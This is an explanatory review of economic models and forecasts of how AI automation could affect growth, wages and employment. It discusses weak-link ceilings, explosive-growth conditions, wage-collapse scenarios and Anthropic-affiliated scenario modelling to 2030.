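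Actual gains would be smaller than the table suggests, because machines cost money and a redundant programmer may be unable or unwilling to become a nurse. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP and nothing else changed, output would rise by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3. If labour were the only input and the displaced workers could do the remaining tasks as well as the people already there, the ceiling formula would give a rise of about 78 percent. Much of the benefit of automation therefore depends on whether displaced workers can move into the remaining tasks.

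The ceilings are levels of output, not permanent rates of growth. An economy would grow by 4.7 percent a year if it quadrupled its output in 30 years, and by 15 percent a year if it did so in ten. In either case, if AI then stopped taking over new tasks, growth would fall back to the rate at which people improved at the tasks they still did. So weak links don't rule out a decade of very fast growth, but machines would have to keep taking over more work to sustain it.

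### Why the acceleration may come late

Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will accelerate growth, but expects weak links to delay the acceleration. A desktop computer now gives people about 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s. Economists can invert a matrix almost instantly, but they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

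The same has been true of whole economies. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. Jones doesn't think this shows that those technologies achieved little. Ideas in any one field get harder to find, so growth might have slowed without a series of new technologies, and AI could turn out to be the next in the series. But he also thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. (Anthropic approached Jones about a job after the article had reached the proof stage, and he has worked there since 30 June.)

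Under the formula, the largest gains come when automation is nearly complete. Each halving of the work that still needs people multiplies the ceiling by the same amount, which is 2.7 if σ is 0.3. The first halving requires machines to take over 50 percent of all tasks, but going from 98 to 99 percent is also a halving and requires only one percent of tasks. An economy could automate most of its work with fairly modest results and then gain enormously from the last few percent, which may also be the hardest to automate.

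Jones and Tonetti try to measure past automation. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. With σ at 0.3, the ceiling formula converts that change into a sixfold gain, or about 2.5 percent a year. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. On these figures, steady growth depended on machines steadily taking over new tasks. The paper estimates that 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since 1950 would have been lost if machines had only got better at the tasks they already did that year.

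This result relies heavily on a chatbot's reading of economic history, which the paper calls a "heroic measurement". If tasks were really automated at half the measured rate, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with machines also taking over some of the work of finding new ideas. In their March 2026 draft they consider two rates of progress:

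- **Machines improve as they have across private business.** Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than they would have been at a constant 2 percent.
- **Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.** Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

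The second simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate, so the economy is not on that path yet. In the first, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines will eventually do everything or must always leave 3 percent of tasks to people. After that, if people always keep some tasks, growth ends up at the rate at which people improve, an assumed 0.5 percent a year. If the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth slowly climbs towards 19 percent. Output can therefore grow very fast while people still have some work to do, as long as their share keeps shrinking.

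Both simulations base their pace of automation on past machines. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak about this work, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because he expects automation to happen much sooner than Jones does. They could disagree about this timing even if they agreed completely about weak links.

### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept much of what AI developers predict about the technology. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), they call themselves "extremely bullish" and think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They add that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous, which is hard to reconcile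 with "extremely unlikely".

They recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a good way to catch careless predictions, but its weakness is that most people would find a tenfold increase in 15 years absurd because no large economy has ever managed it. Every large economy so far has depended on human labour, and the dispute is about whether that will remain true.

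The ceiling formula offers another check. It gives the share of today's human work that AI would have to make free within 15 years to produce each growth rate through automation alone:

| Growth for 15 years | Output after 15 years | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 percent | 2 times | 50% | 38% | 29% | 19% |
| 10 percent | 4.2 times | 76% | 63% | 51% | 35% |
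| 16.6 percent | 10 times | 90% | 80% | 68% | 50% |

With σ at 0.3, growth of 10 percent would require machines to take over nearly 7 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate at 1.7 percent. Even baseline growth of 4 to 5 percent would require about twice the historical rate, unless the extra growth came from somewhere else.

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth:

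1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research and development.

The first two are the most important. In September 2026 AI could do a lot of computer work, but it couldn't rewire an old building. If people respond to cheap software and films by spending more on live sport and human carers, the automated share of the economy will shrink, as agriculture's did. The fifth seems less necessary. If AI made two-thirds of today's human tasks nearly free within 15 years, output could grow by 10 percent a year without any explosion in other technology. Moll and Imas acknowledge that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth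 from automation, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour.

Forecasts of much faster growth may not contradict the weak-link model either. In the research group Epoch AI's model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. If σ were 0.5, making 30 percent of tasks free could at most double output, and growth of 20 percent a year would do that in less than four years. Growth could continue at that rate only if AI kept taking over more tasks, as it does in Epoch AI's model. Even in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which sets out an AI company's economic model, growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario.

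Moll has also bet on his view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. He and Andrew Ho win unless American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump wouldn't be enough. Moll and Ho have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill. If the winners take the losers' stakes, betting on fast growth pays off on average whenever its chance is above 20 percent, so MacAskill and the others could still think that Moll will probably win.

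### How well is σ known?

Output has a ceiling only if σ is below 1, and the ceiling's height depends on how far below 1 it is. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that finds an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and more recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates. When machines get cheaper, companies use them for new tasks as well as old ones, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than tasks are.

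They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of national income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. One would expect this if σ were below 1, because people would then spend a smaller share of their income on something as it became abundant.

This is fairly good evidence about the past but weaker evidence about AI, because a conventional computer usually needs a person to decide what it should do. A company with more computers still needed accountants, whereas a company with capable AI agents might reorganise its work to remove some of the human steps. Elasticities can also change. Lashkari, Li and colleagues, in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, model the spread of computer vision and find that the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1.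 This fall is a reason to doubt that any single constant will hold throughout the transition, although the elasticity between labour and AI is not the same as the elasticity between tasks.

Growth from automation is roughly *x*/(1−σ), where *x* is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With *x* fixed, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore a little more than doubles growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gulf between economists and AI researchers largely to their views on weak links. But if one person expects *x* to stay near 2 percent and another expects 15 percent, that difference affects their growth forecasts much more than any plausible disagreement about σ.

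Estimates of damage are far more sensitive. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) reports two results from the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper reissued on 23 November. Making tasks worth 1 percent of GDP ten times more productive raises output by less than 1 percent, but making them ten times less productive immediately cuts output by 68 percent. The basic model gives the 68 percent figure if σ is 0.2 and nobody can move to help with the failing tasks. The loss is 39 percent with σ at 0.3 and only 8 percent at 0.5. A cyberattack on a small but essential industry could clearly do disproportionate harm, but the 68 percent figure shouldn't be taken as a prediction.

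### New tasks and AI-made goods

The weak-link model assumes a fixed list of tasks, but real economies keep adding new ones, such as computer repair. If every task is essential, a new one may not raise the ceiling on output, because it is another potential bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by treating most novelty as a new way to do an old task. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people invent new goods that require new tasks, and report that it leads to many of the same predictions.

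New goods are a stronger reason to doubt the ceiling if AI can make them without human help and people will buy them instead of human services. Suppose people spend half their money on AI-made goods and half on human services, and AI then makes its goods a hundred times more plentiful. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 0.5, total output rises by a factor of 1.98, and further progress can't raise that factor above 2. If σ is 2, output rises by a factor of about 30 and can keep rising.

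People would accept AI substitutes more readily for some services than for others. Many would accept an AI tutor that taught their child well, but far fewer would pay to watch robots play football. Each switch to an AI tutor would remove a weak link without anyone having to automate human teaching exactly as it is now. Past spending can't show how many services will turn out to be like tutoring, because most have never had good substitutes.

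The difference between scaled automation and general superintelligence could also affect growth here. The ceiling already assumes that machines do their share of the work instantly and at no cost, so applying more intelligence to the same work would not raise it. A superintelligent system could still raise output by taking over the remaining tasks or finding ways to do without them. For example, it might design a robot that could rewire an old building. Jones and Tonetti's other examples of work likely to need people for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If families insist on a person for that work, the limit is their preference, which a more intelligent machine would not necessarily change.

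## What happens to growth when machines can do everything people do, or more?

People remain weak links because their number can't be increased quickly to meet demand. A company with a profitable factory can build another in a year or two, but a new worker takes about twenty years to raise, and higher output doesn't lead people to have more children. If machines could do every task, this limit would disappear, because an economy that needed more workers could build them and use their output to help pay for still more.

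### A workforce that can be built

In an economy that still needs people, doubling the amount of capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) might raise output by about 27 percent. Doubling it again would add another 27 percent at twice the cost, because the same workers would have to make use of ever more equipment. When machines can do everything, twice as much capital produces twice as much output. The growth rate is then simple to calculate:

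growth = output per unit of capital × saving rate − depreciation

Suppose an economy has $100 trillion of capital, which produces $50 trillion of output a year. It saves 40 percent of that output and spends the $20 trillion on new machines, while $5 trillion of old ones wear out. The next year it has $115 trillion of capital and produces $57.5 trillion. It has grown by 0.5 × 40 percent − 5 percent = 15 percent, and it can grow at that rate every year without new inventions or machines cleverer than people.

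The formula doesn't guarantee fast growth, though. According to Epoch AI, the world saves about 27 percent of its output, which would cut the growth rate in the example to 8.5 percent. The world also produces only about $0.24 a year per dollar of capital. If that ratio held after full automation, growth would be less than 2 percent. Growth might well be higher, because cheap digital workers could get much more out of existing factories and offices. Much depends on the cost of building a machine that can replace a worker.

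Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tried to estimate this cost. They started with a rough figure for how much computing the human brain does and worked out that hardware able to match it would cost about $15,000. In their simplest model, which has no technological progress, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if:

cost per digital worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. At $15,000 per worker, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough. But a higher estimate of the brain's computing raises the cost to $150,000, and the economy would then have to save everything it produced. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold difference in cost might delay explosive growth by only eight years or so.

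The calculation leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. If every digital worker needed one, the required saving rate would be over 80 percent. Many jobs don't need a body, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the 80 percent figure suggests that physical work could matter more to the result than the price of computing.

### When growth itself speeds up

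Growth of 15 percent a year is fast, but the rate is constant. Aghion, Jones and Jones examine what could make the growth rate keep rising, and distinguish two kinds of "growth explosion". In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given time. In a Type II explosion, or singularity, output becomes infinite by a particular date.

A Type I explosion needs only full automation of production and a steady flow of inventions. If inventions raise output per unit of capital by 2 percent a year in the example above, growth starts at 17 percent, because the 2 percent adds to the original 15. After 35 years each machine produces twice as much, so saving the same share of output adds new machines twice as fast, and growth is about 37 percent. After 70 years it is about 77 percent.

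For a Type II explosion, machines have to do the inventing too. In the simplest version, the level of technology, *A*, determines its own growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^φ

The exponent φ (phi) is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if they make them harder to find. If φ is 0.5 and technology starts growing by 2 percent a year, the rate reaches 4 percent after 50 years, 8 percent after 75 and 20 percent after 90, and it becomes infinite after 100. For most of that century, nobody would be able to tell from the growth rate alone that a singularity was coming.

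In the fuller version of this example, people still make all the goods and machines do only the research, so a singularity doesn't require machines to do everything. This version does require φ to be above zero, which is a serious obstacle because much of the evidence suggests that ideas get harder to find. Aghion and his co-authors think AI might ease one cause of this, since a machine could master far more existing knowledge than a person can, but that it can't help where ideas are simply scarce.

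If machines make the goods as well, though, growth can accelerate even when ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu give the condition:

return to capital + return to research > 1

If twice as much capital produces twice as much, the return to capital is 1, so any positive return to research is enough to meet the condition that the two sum to more than 1. With a return to research of 0.32, a figure taken from estimates for the US economy, doubling all inputs would multiply output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5, and the economy could reinvest the surplus. The condition would fail if the return to capital were below 0.68, for example because new factories had to compete for limited land.

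Aghion and colleagues also show that a singularity is possible when machines do only part of both kinds of work. Let *p* be the share of production tasks that machines do and *q* the share of research tasks. If better technology raises output in proportion, the condition is:

*q* / ((1 − *p*)(1 − φ)) > 1

With φ at 0.5, automating half of each is enough. With φ at −2, close to what the American estimates imply, machines would have to do more than three-quarters of each. But this condition holds only when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. When it is below 1, as in the weak-link models, automating a fixed share of tasks short of 100 percent can't produce a singularity.

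Growth could also slow down. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, find that standard models allow outcomes from negative growth to infinite output. Aghion and colleagues describe one way growth could fall. In their example, every invention needs a step done by machines and then a step done by people. If machines make their step almost instant, each new product soon loses its market to the next, so companies have little reason to pay for the human step.

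### Two estimates of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 percent. They consider it about as likely as not this century, provided that AI able to do most or all human tasks arrives by then, and regard odds below 20 percent as unreasonably low. Their main evidence is that many different growth models agree. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the models assume that AI can substitute for human workers at a reasonable cost. They also warn that they are applying the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

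Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the path to full automation. Investment pays for chips and better algorithms, which allow AI to do more tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output funds more investment. Under the model's default settings, AI that can do every task needs about 60 billion times as much effective computing power as the largest training run at the start of 2025. During the transition, the simulated world economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3 percent a year.

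In Epoch AI's model, growth passes 30 percent a year when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. Epoch AI also ran a version with three obstacles: displaced workers never move to other tasks, AI developers don't take all the benefits of their research into account, and investors think there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30 percent. In that version, the economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around the point of full automation.

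But in the default version, the world economy also grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. Modeled investment in AI is $25 trillion in 2025, a year when even a $500 billion commitment seemed enormous. These figures result from assuming that a single planner, who knows in advance that full automation is possible, makes all the decisions. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so it makes sense for the planner to spend heavily to replace them sooner. Real investors can't be certain that full automation is possible, and they can't expect to collect all the gains.

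The implausible investment makes the growth estimates less reliable, as well as the dates, because growth at any given level of automation depends heavily on how fast automation is advancing, which in turn depends on that investment. The figure of 30 percent growth at 50 to 70 percent automation is therefore not much more reliable than the forecast for 2027.

Other simplifications push the model's growth rates in both directions. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the model leaves out AI-driven invention in the wider economy, which probably makes its growth rates too low. Epoch AI adds that the model lets AI do physical work without robots, which makes them too high. *On not feeling the AGI* criticises the model for leaving out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, so that it doesn't show what to expect if there is no takeoff (a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities).

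### When wages rise and when they collapse

Fast growth could make workers much richer or much poorer. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), the outcome depends on how fast automation advances relative to the building of machines.

Their model ranks tasks by complexity, roughly how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. A unit of capital and a worker are equally productive at tasks that both can do. At the start, there are 4.6 units of capital per worker and machines can do 61 percent of tasks. Workers are thinly spread over important work that machines can't do, so they earn high wages.

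If machines suddenly become able to do more tasks before anyone has time to build more machines, workers crowd into the shrinking set of human tasks. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, once machines can do 82 percent of tasks, there are as many workers for each human task as there are units of capital for each automated one. Any further automation forces some workers to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns, about 64 percent below the starting wage. The remaining 18 percent of tasks still need people, but there are more than enough people to do them.

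Building more machines makes workers scarce again. If there are always some tasks left for people, the long-run result depends on how quickly automation advances. Korinek and Suh's equations and parameters give these figures:

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 percent | 10 percent |
| 9 percent | 18 percent |
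| 12 percent | 12 percent |
| 15 percent | 6 percent |
| More than 18 percent | None; wages fall to what capital earns |

Faster automation is good for workers up to a rate of 9 percent, because it makes the economy more productive and there are enough machines to take advantage of it. Above that rate, the economy can't build machines fast enough to keep workers scarce, and wage growth slows. So two forecasters could agree that AI will automate nearly everything and still disagree about whether wages will rise while that happens.

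Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages nearly keep pace.
- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly at first but collapse before full automation. The economy goes on to grow by 18 percent a year.
- **AGI in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years, and growth takes off sooner.
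- **A burst of automation.** AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines.

The 18 percent figure assumes that people save 56 percent of their income because the return on machines is so high. If they saved 27 percent, as the world does now, the same formula would give 3.5 percent growth. The households in Korinek and Suh's model also own all the capital, so a collapse in wages doesn't make them poor. In a real economy, many people own little besides their ability to work.

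In this model, wages rise in step with technology after full automation, so they need not stay low forever. They would take about 52 years to return to their starting level if technology improved by 2 percent a year, and about 11 years if it improved by 10 percent. Faster invention would therefore benefit workers a lot, even if they had lost every advantage over machines.

Wages can collapse if production depends on a resource that nobody can make more of. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals have a 10 percent share of production, wages peak after about ten years and collapse after 25, even under business as usual. This happens because the shortage slows the building of machines but doesn't slow automation.

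### Will people always have something to do?

*Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023) describes two possibilities for human work. In one, there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, so people can always move on to something harder when machines take over their old tasks. In the other, there is a limit, and machines will eventually be able to do even the most complex task a person can do.

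The argument for a limit on human abilities is that a brain is a physical organ with a finite capacity for computing, so it can only do tasks up to some level of complexity. The computing power available to machines keeps growing and will at some point exceed what those tasks require. The weakest step is assuming that enough computing power is all a machine needs. A robot nurse might also need data that can only come from years of looking after patients.

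Korinek and Suh answer the common objection that technology has always created new jobs by arguing, much as Jones and Tonetti do, that new jobs mostly combine old abilities in new ways. Prompt engineers, for example, write instructions and judge the results, which people could do long before language models existed. A machine with the same abilities could do the new job too.

This seems right about ability. The first picture is hard to accept literally, but it may still describe the next few decades if the most complex tasks are far beyond today's machines. People could also choose to keep some jobs for themselves, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could technically do everything.

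Even in the second picture, people can still find work, but a worker who is as productive as a machine can earn no more than it costs to use the machine. That wage might not be enough to live on.

### What ability beyond the human level adds

The models so far measure AI mainly by how many tasks it can do and how much work it gets through, so they don't require machines to be better than people. If a superhuman engineer only does the work of ten ordinary ones, ten ordinary digital engineers could do the same work, and the result is still scaled automation.

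In the simple growth formula, greater ability could raise growth by making each machine more productive. In the example with 15 percent growth, doubling the number of machines doubles output but leaves the growth rate at 15 percent. Making every machine twice as productive raises the growth rate to 1 × 40 percent − 5 percent = 35 percent. Many ordinary designers might eventually find the same improvement. Superhuman ability matters if it finds such improvements much sooner, or finds ones that ordinary designers never would.

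There are several ways in which it might do so, and the main models cover them unevenly:

| What greater ability might bring | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Faster invention | Aghion and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu, and an extension of Korinek and Suh, mostly as more research effort |
| Better robots and other physical technology | The superintelligence example in Aghion and colleagues |
| Ways round bottlenecks | Erdil and Besiroglu, in words only |
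| Goods and services that people could never produce | None of these models |

Aghion and colleagues deal with superintelligence most directly. They divide work into cognitive and physical tasks and let an AI improve its own cognitive ability until that ability is unlimited. If physical tasks are essential, this has only a modest direct effect on output, because those tasks still limit production. But the AI might also invent better physical technology. Output would then explode too, unless that technology has a fixed maximum, perhaps set by the laws of physics.

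Neither assumption is based on evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Computers became enormously faster over decades without accelerating economic growth, which is a mild reason for caution about expecting superintelligence to accelerate it. Power plants have improved far less than computers, partly because thermodynamics limits their efficiency. But a superintelligence could look for better ways to build them, which an ordinary computer can't do.

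GATE does not address this question. Epoch AI says the model will probably make poor predictions around and after full automation. Once AI can do every human task, GATE stops allocating computing power to training because more training would add nothing in the model. In reality, more training might allow AI to do valuable things that no person can.

Erdil and Besiroglu list the economic value of superhuman intelligence as an open question. They mention a rough guess that a brain twice as large might be worth four times as much. If it also cost twice as much to run, a given amount of human-level work would cost half as much as before. In their simplest model, the saving rate needed for explosive growth would then fall from 20 to about 12 percent. They also suggest that general problem-solving ability could affect many obstacles to growth at once. An AI clever enough to get round a shortage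 of land might also be good at getting round a shortage of energy, so the obstacles may be less independent than they look.

### Narrative forecasts and the value of GDP as a warning

Some well-known forecasts make large economic claims without relying on a growth model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over a decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put growth at 30 percent a year or more.

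The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is hard to test. World growth took generations to rise from near zero to a little over 2 percent a year, so a much smaller change within a decade could feel more dramatic. Aschenbrenner's figure is easier to test. It matches Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, but they give only even odds of reaching that threshold by 2100, assuming human-level AI arrives.

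Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, thinks growth may stay ordinary until a superintelligence kills everyone, so there would be no warning in GDP. This could happen if laws and slow adoption limited existing AI's effect on the economy while AI inside a laboratory quickly became far more capable.

The claim that economic growth would give little warning of superintelligence is easier to defend than the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. If a company went from automated research to superintelligence within a year, hospitals, builders and schools would hardly have begun to use the new systems, and the statistics would lag further behind. In GATE, the economy grows very fast long before full automation, but only because the model assumes heavy investment and immediate use. Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone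 depends on what it would want and whether people could stop it, and a growth model can't determine either.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues plot five possible paths for world income per person, from an intelligence explosion to human extinction. They think the forecasts differ so much mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. That explains the gap between forecasts of modest and explosive growth better than it explains Yudkowsky's position, since he expects AI more capable than AGI but possibly no unusual growth.

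### Physical limits, regulation and demand

No economy can grow forever on a finite planet, but the limits may be a long way off. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that only about 1.5 percent of the world's habitable land is built up and that the Earth receives roughly a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use. Even under Epoch AI's pessimistic assumptions about future chips, the energy the world uses today could run enough computing to match about 80 billion workers at the most demanding tasks, compared with the world's current workforce of about 3.6 billion.

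This is a good reply to the claim that physical limits would prevent explosive growth from starting, but a weaker one to the claim that they would soon end it. At 30 percent a year, output grows a hundredfold in less than 18 years and a thousandfold in just over 26. Unless the economy used land and energy much more efficiently, it would use up these margins within a generation.

A scarce resource would usually slow growth before stopping it. Suppose a fixed supply of minerals accounts for 10 percent of production in the economy with 15 percent growth. Once that economy has a thousand times as much capital, each machine produces half as much as before, and the stock of machines grows by about 5 percent a year.

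The time needed for construction may also limit growth. At 30 percent growth a year, output doubles every 2.6 years, and a chip factory takes about two years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China sustained growth of around 10 percent a year, and at times reached 15 percent, without AI to help plan and build. They also find that delays of a few years in putting investment to use would reduce the growth rate only slightly.

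O'Neill and colleagues object on environmental grounds. Efficiency gains often lead people to produce and consume more, and they expect the scale of an explosively growing economy to outweigh any savings from efficiency. Growth of 15 percent a year for 20 years would make the economy 16 times as large, so the damage per unit of output would have to fall by 94 percent to keep total damage the same. This is a stronger argument that such growth would be harmful than that it couldn't happen, although the harm might lead governments to restrict it.

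Governments could also limit large training runs, or require a person to supervise AI in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to hold growth down for decades, because AI would be so valuable and would become cheaper to train. They compare the problem to controlling nuclear weapons, which international agreements have only partly achieved. They also point out that from the 1780s to the 1840s Britain tried to keep its textile machinery and skilled workers from going abroad, but smugglers largely defeated the effort.

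The British case shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, so it isn't a close match for a rule about who may sign a prescription. That rule applies at home, where officials can inspect every hospital, and it might last a long time if doctors and patients both wanted it. But slower growth could still be very fast by ordinary standards. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a 10,000-fold increase in output over 80 years wouldn't count as explosive, yet it would mean growth of about 12 percent a year.

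The demand objection is that people may not want what machines produce. They might insist on human teachers and therapists, just as they watch human chess players although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even if people wanted a human for a quarter of all tasks, and found it hard to substitute anything else, output could still rise eightfold. Growth would be explosive if that rise happened within about eight years.

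They also point out that if people preferred to spend most of their money on one another's services, measured GDP growth could stay modest while energy use, chip production and military strength grew explosively. GDP could then be a poor warning that AI was transforming the physical world, even if the transformation took decades.

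## What do scenario models and expert surveys predict for growth and jobs?

Full automation may be decades away, and most governments and workers are more concerned with the next few years, when machines will do only part of the work. Two large studies from 2026 cover this period. In one, economists at the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, modeled the American economy up to 2030. In the other, researchers asked economists, AI experts, forecasters and members of the public what they expected.

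### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, who built the Anthropic model, divide American workers into two groups. About 62 percent work in cognitive occupations, such as management, teaching, sales and office work. The rest, from electricians to cleaners, do work that AI doesn't affect in the model. Each scenario depends mainly on five assumptions about AI at the start of 2030:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
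|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work that AI can do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people actually use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on work that uses AI, compared with before | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI-assisted work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI automates | 50 | 25 | 0 |

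Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's work that involves AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent depending on the scenario. The same calculation for mid-2026 gives 1.4 percent, so the share would have to grow 21-fold in three and a half years to reach the extreme scenario. In the more disruptive scenarios, displaced workers also find it harder to change occupation.

The gain in total factor productivity follows roughly from Hulten's rule:

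productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share AI can do × share of that in use × gain per task

For the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. (The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57.) GDP rises by more than that because businesses also buy more computers and other equipment for AI to run on. The full model gives these results for the start of 2030:

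| Result | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
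| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the others earn less than they would have without AI. Electricians and cleaners earn much more, because the economy has grown and their labour has become relatively scarce. Workers as a whole earn almost the same as they would have without AI. Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher.

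The 15 percent growth rate applies only to the final year. From mid-2026 to the start of 2030, growth averages about 10 percent a year, far above any rate a large rich economy has achieved.

None of these scenarios requires superintelligence. Even in the extreme one, AI is involved in just under half of cognitive work, makes that work about 55 percent cheaper, and doesn't have to do anything a competent office worker couldn't. This partial automation still raises growth to more than seven times its normal rate and pushes unemployment higher than it was after the 2008 financial crisis. The model would represent a far more able AI only as a larger cost saving.

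### What decides how workers fare

The results for workers depend heavily on how quickly wages adjust, which economists can't predict well for a shock of this kind. If wages for cognitive work adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, they would be 42 percent below their no-AI level, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If those wages adjusted very slowly, they would be 3 percent above their no-AI level, with unemployment at 24 percent. The standard version of the scenario falls between these cases.

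The effects on GDP and wages also depend on how easily the economy can add capital, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation. If investors supply only 1 percent more capital for each 1 percent rise in its rental price, the extreme scenario raises GDP by 21 percent and lowers the average wage by 9 percent. If they supply as much as businesses want at the old price, GDP rises by 43 percent and the average wage by 30 percent.

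Workers can also do badly when AI is less capable. Korinek and colleagues combine the AI abilities of the substantial scenario with the disruption of the extreme one and a limited supply of capital. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but keeping cognitive workers' incomes at their no-AI level would take 84 percent of that gain. In the extreme scenario, it would take a little over a third. Workers' losses depend largely on how much work AI takes over, and the savings on that work determine how much money is available to compensate them. AI that is barely cheaper than the people it replaces could therefore be the hardest to deal with politically.

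The model leaves out several things that could change these results:

- **Robots.** AI can't compete with manual workers, who therefore look safer than they may be. This is the main reason the model stops at 2030.
- **Feedback from research.** AI-assisted research raises productivity slightly but doesn't help AI automate more work, so the model can't produce an intelligence explosion. Any effect of AI improving itself has to be included in the assumptions from the start.
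- **Lost spending.** Unemployed office workers don't cause further job losses by spending less in shops and restaurants.
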